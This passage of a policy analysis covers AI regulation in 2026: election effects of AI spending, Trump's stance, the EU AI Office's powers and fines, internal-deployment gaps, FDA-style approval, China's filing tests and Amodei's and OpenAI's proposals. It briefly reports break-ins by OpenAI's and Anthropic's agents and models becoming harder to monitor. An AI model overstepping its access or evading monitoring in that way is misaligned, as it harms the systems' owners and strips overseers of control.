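The clearest failure was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to the AI industry spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won one in Colorado. Public First had supported both.

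Democrats also won the House and took offices that Republicans had held for decades, including the governorship of Texas. Governor Greg Abbott had called the state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025. As opposition grew, he announced a halt to new permits for data centres, but he still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium. Voters may not have believed his late change of position, or the national swing may have beaten him regardless.

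Voters were most decisive on local ballot measures, where they approved 40 of 41 restrictions on data centres. These votes can slow the construction of computing capacity, but they affect harmless and dangerous models alike, and developers may build elsewhere.

In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This is consistent with the issue changing how people vote, but a survey taken at one time can't establish that. Some people may have turned against data centres because candidates they already liked had done so.

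Election wins also give supporters of regulation limited power to pass a federal law. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted after the vote that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A committee therefore needs far fewer allies to stop a federal law than to pass one. But the politicians it backs may later disagree with it. The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

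### Trump's changing position

Trump did not settle on either strict control or complete freedom for the AI industry in 2026. His administration held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June, the same month he signed the voluntary testing order. By the autumn, leaders of both companies were calling for a slower pace, but Trump opposed this, arguing that it would give China an advantage. He also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which reports on an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll.

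A president can hold back one model that seems dangerous and still want the industry as a whole to move quickly, so these positions are less contradictory than they look. The June restrictions reduced the chance of a serious cyberattack in the months before the election and gave officials earlier access to Anthropic's most capable models. They also made Trump's later opposition to a slowdown a little easier to defend, since he could point to a case where his administration had acted.

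There is no sign that they won him votes. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, said his administration hadn't taken the risks seriously enough. His ratings might have been worse if a model had caused a disaster in July, but voters had no way to give him credit for avoiding one.

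Refusing to slow the industry brought Trump more tangible rewards. It protected an investment boom, and the White House told Reuters that its priority was a "booming economy" with plenty of jobs. The refusal also kept him on good terms with donors. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that in May, Leading the Future announced spending on Senate candidates whom Trump supported in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, though they have interests besides AI.

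September's voluntary accord with six companies let Trump respond to public concern while placing almost no burden on those donors, because it stated no consequences for a company that ignored it.

Trump can't run for president again, so most of the electoral harm from his position fell on other Republicans. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio lost after the party's own Senate campaign committee warned that data centres were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas, so the defeats hadn't weakened his support for building them at home.

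### Where officials and companies want different things

A company compares the cost of a delay with the few months in which its model will be near the frontier, so its choice doesn't depend on the electoral calendar. An official counts only the harm expected before the next election. In the worked example, the official prefers to delay only if more than 47.5% of the expected harm would arrive by then. If the harm would arrive evenly over four years, an official with one year left counts a quarter of it and releases the model. With 1.9 years left, the official is at the break-even point, and with three years left would clearly delay.

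A company whose model causes harm risks lawsuits and lost customers whether or not the government approved the model. Officials can blame the company more easily if they never reviewed the model than if they cleared it. They therefore have some reason to prefer voluntary promises from companies to a formal power to approve models, even if approval would prevent more harm.

Presidents may also worry more about handling an attack badly than about allowing it. Healy and Malhotra found that disaster damage on its own had no clear effect on the president's party. After Katrina, the federal government paid out more than $94.8 billion in relief, yet Republicans lost heavily in the next two elections. The researchers suspect that early coverage of the mishandled emergency response hurt Republicans. A president who drew that lesson might spend more on responding to AI attacks than on stopping a release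 that makes them easier.

The prospect of job losses can make an official more cautious than a company about releasing a model. A model that does the work of ten employees is valuable to the company that sells it, but the people it replaces can vote against whoever allowed it. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. An official could therefore hold back a safe and useful model, which would be a wrongful delay if the gains to everyone else exceeded the workers' losses. Compensating those workers would usually be better than delaying the model, and Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that it would also be popular.

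A company that pauses alone loses business to American and Chinese rivals. With the right legal powers, the government could make every American developer pause together, so that only foreign companies gained, but a president would still have to answer for any lead the country lost. Voters seem less worried about that than Trump is. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

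Officials' and companies' interests align most closely when a disaster would come quickly and be easy to trace. Neither Anthropic nor the White House would have gained from a Fable 5 attack on American hospitals in July. Officials and companies also both gain from rising investment, and campaign donations give officials an indirect share in the industry's profits. Neither group has much reason to worry about harm that appears ten years later, after the official has left office and the company has replaced the model many times. People outside the United States can't vote in its elections, so an American official loses little if a model damages a bank in Spain or a power grid in Brazil.

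## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union can set conditions for any company that wants to offer AI models to its roughly 450 million people. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, does this for general-purpose models. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces those rules. No regulator in the United States has comparable statutory powers over frontier models.

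### What a company must do before a European release

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk that a highly capable model will harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

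A company must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's reprint of that part of the Act, lists the other duties. The company must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from developing, releasing or using it. It must also secure the model against intruders and report serious incidents.

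The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts appointed by the Commission, sets out one way to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta hasn't, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another adequate way, and can expect more questions from the Office.

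A signatory first writes a safety framework, which must define the level of risk it will accept. For each model, it then works out how the model could cause large-scale harm, tests for those dangers and adds safeguards. It may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Before the release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report covering the model's characteristics, risks and safeguards, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation.

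The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, or even read it, before the company releases the model. A company in a hurry can send a shorter version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. The code does ban companies from releasing unacceptably risky models, a restriction the governors of California and New York would not accept. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable.

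A company's duties continue after release. It must report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. The Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that the longest deadline for an initial report is 15 days, and that the company must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

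### Powers over models already on the market

These duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Office could only discuss compliance with developers. Its enforcement powers started on August 2, 2026. They come from four articles of the Act: *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on safeguards and withdrawal, and *Article 101* on fines.

| Power | Condition | Known use by early December 2026 |
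|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | The Commission needs them to check compliance | Several requests since August |
| Evaluate a model, with access to source code if needed | The information is insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | None |
| Request safeguards | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" | None |
| Request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" | None |
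| Fine the company | It broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond | None |

The Act doesn't expressly require an evaluation before the Commission asks a company to withdraw a model, so in an emergency the Commission could perhaps ask within days. But if the company refuses, the Act's penalty is a fine. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A company could therefore keep selling a model for months while it argued. Anthropic had much less room to argue in June, because wilfully breaking US export controls is a crime.

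The Commission can also settle a case by making a company's offer to add safeguards legally binding. This could be its most useful power when a model will be at the frontier for only a few months, since settling would save both sides time. But officials short of time or expertise might accept a vague promise.

### Four months of questions

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

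By then the Commission already knew about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Officials said on July 31 that both companies had told them before going public, The Indian Express reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

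On November 6, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office wanted to know how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. She said companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (interview in ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

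This is a quick start for the Commission, which opened a case against X under another digital law in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. But a model typically spends about seven weeks at the top of Epoch AI's index, so even a much faster investigation could end after the developer had replaced the model. The Office's findings may then affect how the company handles its next model, but they can't stop the release that prompted them.

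The Office's unit that oversees the most capable models is also small, according to Christoph, who cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy group, for at least 160 staff by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups have since asked the EU, in an open letter summarised by Uuk, to check companies' claims about computing use and test results instead of relying on their declarations. The Office does now have the support of a panel of 60 independent scientists, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test advanced models itself.

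### Eleven days' revenue

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year (about eleven days' worth), or €15 million if that is higher. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $67.2 billion in a year, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Suppose a company of that size could release a model six months earlier by skipping safeguards that the Act requires, and that doing so would raise its revenue by 10% over those six months. It would take in an extra $3.4 billion, which is more than the maximum fine. If it kept a third of that after the cost of serving the extra customers, roughly the share that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for GPT-5, it would gain $1.1 billion. A $2 billion fine would then deter the company if it were certain to be fined, but not if the chance were 50%.

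The real deterrent is probably weaker than that, because a fine must be proportionate and the Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a first offence. The cap is also based on the previous year's turnover, which can be far below the current year's for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

The size of the fine depends more on the company's turnover than on the danger. Christoph estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion, because turnover includes advertising and everything else Alphabet sells. Google therefore has much more to lose than Anthropic from the same violation. A small laboratory that publicly releases its model's weights might face a cap of €15 million, even though nobody could recall the copies.

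If Europe supplied a quarter of Anthropic's revenue (a hypothetical share), withdrawing from the European market would cost the company $1.4 billion in revenue a month. Withdrawing only one model would cost less, since customers could switch to an older one.

### What officials in Brussels gain and lose

The Office's permanent staff don't face elections, and they keep their jobs whether a model sells well or badly. Legal procedure gives them some protection from political pressure. It also makes favouritism harder, because the Commission must give reasons and a court can review a fine. In practice, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had neither safeguard. Following legal procedure also makes the Office slower to act.

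The protection is incomplete because the Office is part of the Commission. The commissioners are politicians who also want European companies to adopt AI and compete with American ones. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and the EU has since postponed most of them to December 2027. The EU did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models. At a meeting in November 2026, according to Uuk, the Office reported on both its enforcement and its work to promote innovation.

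European competitiveness can be a reason for either caution or speed. Strict rules for the most capable models mostly burden American developers, which might help a European rival such as Mistral. But a German manufacturer that buys American AI loses if its competitors abroad get a better model first.

The Commission must also consider how Washington will respond, since Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules burden American companies. These threats have not deterred it entirely. In July 2026, it fined Google €890 million under a competition law for digital markets, according to etailment, but it has not yet made a comparable decision under the AI Act.

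Most of the profits from frontier models go to companies outside Europe. California's governor has a reason to protect AI profits and overlook harm elsewhere, whereas a European official has the opposite bias. Suppose that in the worked example, Europe receives a fifth of the public benefits, bears a fifth of the expected harm and gets none of the profit. Immediate release would leave Europe $4 billion worse off, because it would gain $6 billion and expect to lose $10 billion. A six-month delay would leave it $2 billion better off. The official would prefer the delay, as would society as a whole. If most of a model's value were profit, the same official would be too cautious.

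### When a company keeps a model out of Europe

The comparison changes if the company responds by releasing the model everywhere except Europe. Criminals in other countries could still use it against European hospitals and banks. If four fifths of the expected harm to Europe remained, Europe would lose 8 and gain nothing, which is worse than the 4 it would lose by allowing the immediate release.

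The EU therefore gains most when a company improves its safeguards for everybody. A company is likely to do this if Europe is a valuable market and a separate European version would be expensive, a pattern the law professor Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. It is less likely to do so if its main concern is a head start of a few weeks, because it can release the model in America first and do the European paperwork later.

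In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, in the EU, citing unpredictable European regulation. When it published the weights of the Llama 3.2 vision models that September, the licence gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models.

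The dispute was mainly about data protection, in particular whether Meta could train models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, so it isn't direct evidence about the AI Act's safety duties. But it shows that a large company will give up part of the European market, at least for a model it distributes free. The restriction also did little to protect Europeans from misuse, because a criminal could download a copy and ignore the licence that a start-up in Paris would obey.

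### Models used only inside a company

The European rules are weakest for models that companies never release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. OpenAI's case is especially difficult because an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper anticipated this problem in January 2026 in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market. Its recitals explain the law but don't create duties on their own. According to one of them, a model also counts as placed on the market if the company builds it into a system that it puts into service. A company can put a system into service for its own use. The European Commission (2024) notes that the recital's exception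 for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

On this reading, the Act would probably cover a frontier model that staff use in a Paris office, but it is much less clear that it would cover the same model if staff used it only in San Francisco. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption shouldn't apply to a model that helps to develop the next commercial product.

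Even if the Act applies, the Office learns much less about an internal model than about a released one. A company must submit the detailed Model Report only when it places a model on the market. For an internal model, the Office mainly gets the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. It can request more, but it has to know that the model exists and what to ask about.

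California and New York mention internal use explicitly. Both require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". Both also require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but these don't have to include the test results behind them. New York's register of developers won't show which models those companies use.

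An internal model can also change after a company has assessed it, for example if staff train it on the company's own code, connect it to new tools or let it direct other models. The European code requires a new assessment when such changes materially undermine the earlier one, while the American laws let companies define which changes matter. In both cases the company makes the judgment, and it may judge each of twenty small changes harmless even if together they make the system much more dangerous.

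As one remedy, Kwon and Casper discuss applying the rules according to what a model does. A company's duties could begin when it relies on the model for important work, connects it to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. Regulators would still depend on the company to tell them when that happened. The duties could instead begin once the company had used a set total amount of computing to run the model. This would be easier to check, but it would miss a dangerous model that needed little computing.

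Kwon and Casper also suggest barring a company from releasing models until it complies with the rules on internal use. This would suit the AI Office, whose strongest power is over access to the European market, but the Office would first have to discover the violation. Employees may be its best source, and they can report violations through the Commission's confidential channel.

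## Approval before release: drug regulators, China's filing rule and the proposal for AI

A company can release a model in Europe before the AI Office has read its report. Under approval regulation, by contrast, nobody may sell a product until a public agency gives permission, so the product stays off the market if the agency does nothing. The company also has to produce the evidence. The agency can return an incomplete application and wait, whereas an agency that must prove a product dangerous has to suspect a problem and run its own tests.

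### How the FDA came to decide first

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has for decades required companies to get its approval before selling a new drug. A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA a plan for testing it on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency stops it. The company pays for these human trials, which usually grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. It applies to sell the drug only after the trials are finished.

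Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objected. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA, thought the safety data inadequate. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the 60 days started again. She kept this up for more than a year, despite constant pressure from Merrell, until doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

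Kelsey's refusal kept the drug off the market because Merrell couldn't lawfully sell it without her approval. But the law barely restricted experimental use, and the company had given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experiment. Some American babies were harmed. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, made companies prove that their drugs worked, and tightened control over trials. An AI law that covered only general release would leave a similar gap for previews and internal use.

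### Why officials fear a harmful drug more than a missing one

President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. Officials seldom get medals for refusing to approve something, but people could see the harm she had prevented because it had happened in other countries. Usually nobody can identify the people whom a refusal saved or a wrongful delay harmed, whereas journalists can interview the victims of a harmful drug. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings about drugs the agency had approved and, as far as he could find, none about its failure to approve one.

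FDA officials therefore resemble the official in the worked example whom the public blames only for harm, but patients can change this by organising. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency expanded access, and in 1992 it created a faster approval route for drugs that showed early signs of working against serious diseases.

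The officials reviewing an AI model would probably hear more complaints about delay than Schmidt did, because the developer and the large customers waiting for the model know what each week of delay costs them. A rural hospital may never know that it could have used the model to find flaws in its own systems, so officials would hear mostly from the companies best able to cope with a delay.

### How strict approval should be

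Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how much evidence the agency should demand if it wanted only to minimise harm to patients. The conventional standard allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass its trial. Leaving out the patients in the trial itself, whom the full calculation includes, the expected harm is roughly

$$C = N\,(p_0\,\alpha\,c_1 + p_1\,\beta\,c_2)$$

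Here $N$ is the number of patients with the disease, $p_0$ is the probability that the drug is useless, and $p_1$ is the probability that it is effective. The agency approves a useless drug with probability $\alpha$, and each patient then suffers harm $c_1$ from side effects. It rejects an effective drug with probability $\beta$, and each patient then suffers harm $c_2$ from missing the treatment. In a trial of a given size, reducing $\alpha$ increases $\beta$.

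The researchers took the severity of each disease from US health data and assumed that a new drug was as likely to work as not. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best value of $\alpha$ was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional standard. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the conventional standard was too lenient. They repeated the calculation for 25 of the most lethal diseases.

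The reasoning is simpler once a trial is over. If the drug now has a probability $q$ of working, approval costs each patient $(1-q)c_1$ on average and rejection costs $qc_2$. The agency should approve when

$$q > \frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}$$

If going without an effective drug is nine times as bad as taking a useless one, a 10% chance that the drug works is enough for the agency to approve it. If going without is only a quarter as bad, the agency should require an 80% chance.

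A more lenient standard would also encourage companies to submit weaker drugs, so the assumption that half of them work would no longer hold. Still, the calculation is a good argument against holding every product to one standard. An AI regulator should demand more evidence about a model that can break into power grids than about one that is slightly better at drafting letters. Setting the exact standard is much harder for AI, because nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much harm a wrongful release would do.

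### What deadlines do to reviewers

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. It now aims to finish an ordinary review in ten months and an urgent one in six. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals began to cluster in the weeks just before the deadlines.

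Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline group. If 1% of the other drugs were withdrawn, that would mean about 5% of the deadline group were. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The odds that the drug later received the FDA's most serious warning were 4.4 times as high for the deadline group. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2012 study.

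Hurried reviewing seems a better explanation than the difficulty of the drugs. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, but the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer.

The deadlines may have been worthwhile anyway. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. An AI regulator would need deadlines too, because officials afraid of blame could otherwise delay indefinitely. But any deadline short enough to suit AI companies would put almost every decision under the pressure that Carpenter and colleagues found harmful.

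### China's security assessment and filing

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) already require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before it launches a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator and censor, runs the system, which covers many AI services. Although the procedure is called filing, in practice companies wait for the regulator's consent. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after getting clearance.

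A technical document from a national standards committee set out the tests in 2024, and a national standard followed in 2025. Under the 2024 document, the company checks samples of its training data for illegal or harmful content. It then asks the model at least 1,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The risks include subversion, discrimination, violations of privacy and commercial secrets, and inaccurate answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

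The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a company can't pass by making a model that refuses everything. Few Western safety frameworks limit needless refusals in this way, although such refusals do the same kind of harm as wrongly delaying a release, on a smaller scale.

A 90% pass rate makes sense for a regulator that wants to limit the spread of forbidden opinions, but much less for catastrophic risks, since one correct set of instructions for a biological weapon could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

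China's filing procedure mainly serves the Communist Party's interest in controlling political speech. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing companies' models themselves, often with questions about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. The procedure also gives users some protection from fraud and discrimination, but it does very little to protect a foreign bank whose computers a model could break into, because the tests aren't designed to measure hacking ability.

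The Chinese state wants its AI companies to succeed, and its regulator had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024. The rules exempt research and products that companies don't offer to the public in China, so they largely don't cover internal deployment. They also don't clearly restrict publishing model weights, which people abroad can download. China's system shows that a government can make AI companies wait for permission without stopping the industry. It is much weaker evidence that such a system can prevent severe harm, because the regulator doesn't publish the applications it refuses.

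### From release gates to the November proposals

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed phasing in an approval requirement for frontier AI. Companies would first have to announce large training runs, then assess their risks, and might eventually need permission to start them, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. At a later "release gate", a regulator could demand more tests or safeguards if it wasn't satisfied. Companies that refused to take part would lose access to the most advanced chips.

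The White House considered something similar in the spring of 2026. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #167*, on his blog thezvi, that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had compared the idea to FDA approval. Mowshowitz called that approach the worst option unless the aim was to pause American AI without China doing the same. He also reported that the White House had already vetoed wider access to Mythos. The June order rejected mandatory licensing, though de facto licensing followed within weeks.

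Dario Amodei asked for a formal system that same month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that the transparency laws his company had supported were no longer enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted an agency, based on the US aviation regulator, that could block or withdraw a dangerous AI model.

Amodei (2026) went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which starts from the view that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build and govern it. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants companies to slow down enough to build AI safely, and he outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds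 its own successors, and controls on the pace of progress.

Under the testing part, government agencies or licensed outsiders would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Covering internal use would fill the gap that American and European laws leave. A separate provision would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no values for them.

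The proposed speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic now imposes a 14-day wait on itself. A company could still sell the model during the wait if regulators allowed its release, so the rule would slow research more than revenue.

A power to block is weaker than a requirement for approval, because an overworked agency may let everything through by failing to act, as the FDA could before 1962. Amodei compares his proposal with the mandatory rules for aircraft and drugs, but whether it would work like them depends on whether a developer could release a model before the regulator had answered.

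Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay on the same day, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The essay also proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug approval does. But Altman and Brockman name no public body that would judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and no penalty for a company that fails to show they are. Elsewhere, OpenAI has asked for mandatory federal standards, so this omission doesn't necessarily mean it opposes enforcement.

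Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to define the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word, or part of a word, that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower figure.

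Perplexity is easy to measure, but comparisons are fair only if companies use the same test text and allow for differences in how their models divide words. It is also a poor guide to what a model will do with its abilities. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in their safeguards, tools or training in cyberattacks. OpenAI would make the first threshold depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model, which is more directly related to the danger but harder to measure.

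Some politicians want much more than either company does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two other proposals from November. Representative Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would set minimum federal rules, and California's plan includes emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories.

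### Why a company might want its rivals regulated too

Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each can release now or wait for better safeguards. The table gives hypothetical profits in billions of dollars, with company A's first.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A releases now | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

A earns more by releasing now whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both release and each earns 5. If both waited, neither would lose customers to the other and both would avoid some lawsuits and public anger, so each would earn 6. Even a company that cared only about profit would therefore support a law that made both wait, but it would break a voluntary agreement to wait.

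OpenAI's call for shared safeguards fits this pattern. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, reads Amodei's essay as asking Congress to impose on all his competitors the kind of brake Anthropic has applied to itself. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

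A US law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, which Amodei estimates are six to twelve months behind American ones. If they didn't slow down, a single wait of 60 to 90 days could use up a sixth to a half of that lead. He would respond by tightening controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to foreign data centres. Those controls would help make a slowdown safe, and would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

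Critics see self-interest in such proposals. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation that serves their own interests, for instance by keeping out new competitors. Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator has come to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering, and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups.

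Amodei replied that California's law exempted smaller companies from its main duties and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 has similar exemptions. According to The Decoder, it would cover only developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup that builds products on Claude would have no new duties.

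This answers the charge for most startups, but not for a company trying to join the leaders. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a developer earning just over $500 million, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. The rules could also favour hosted models over open weights, for example by requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model. There may be good safety reasons for that, but it would benefit Anthropic, which sells hosted access.

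Parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. An industry writing rules for its own benefit would usually ask for protection from both stricter state laws and lawsuits. The power to block internal use would also restrict Anthropic severely, because its business plan relies on using its models to build their successors.

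Anthropic's own delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears. Ortutay reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The announcement clearly didn't frighten investors, though other news may have caused the rise, and investors may have expected the delay to be profitable later.

Sacks's charge is more convincing as a warning about how officials would apply the law. The government has few people who understand frontier models, so it would probably borrow staff, tests and thresholds from the companies it regulates. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder whom Freedom Bunker quotes, complains that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The FDA also depends on industry to some extent, since company fees pay for much of its drug review. But companies pay those fees whether or not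 the agency approves the drug, and the agency can hire from universities and hospitals as well as industry. A regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer independent experts to choose from.

When a company stands to gain from a rule, that is a good reason to have people without a stake in the companies write the tests, and to let smaller and open-weight developers challenge those tests. But the company's self-interest isn't a good reason to reject a rule that would also benefit the public.

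### Where a model differs from a drug

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether approval suits AI in *An FDA for AI?*; Carpenter also led the study of FDA deadlines. They define approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on required experiments, and conclude that simply copying it would work badly for frontier AI. A regulator would struggle to define the product and to estimate dangers whose probabilities nobody knows. Risks can also spread from one system or user to others, and many companies may train, adapt and deploy a single model.

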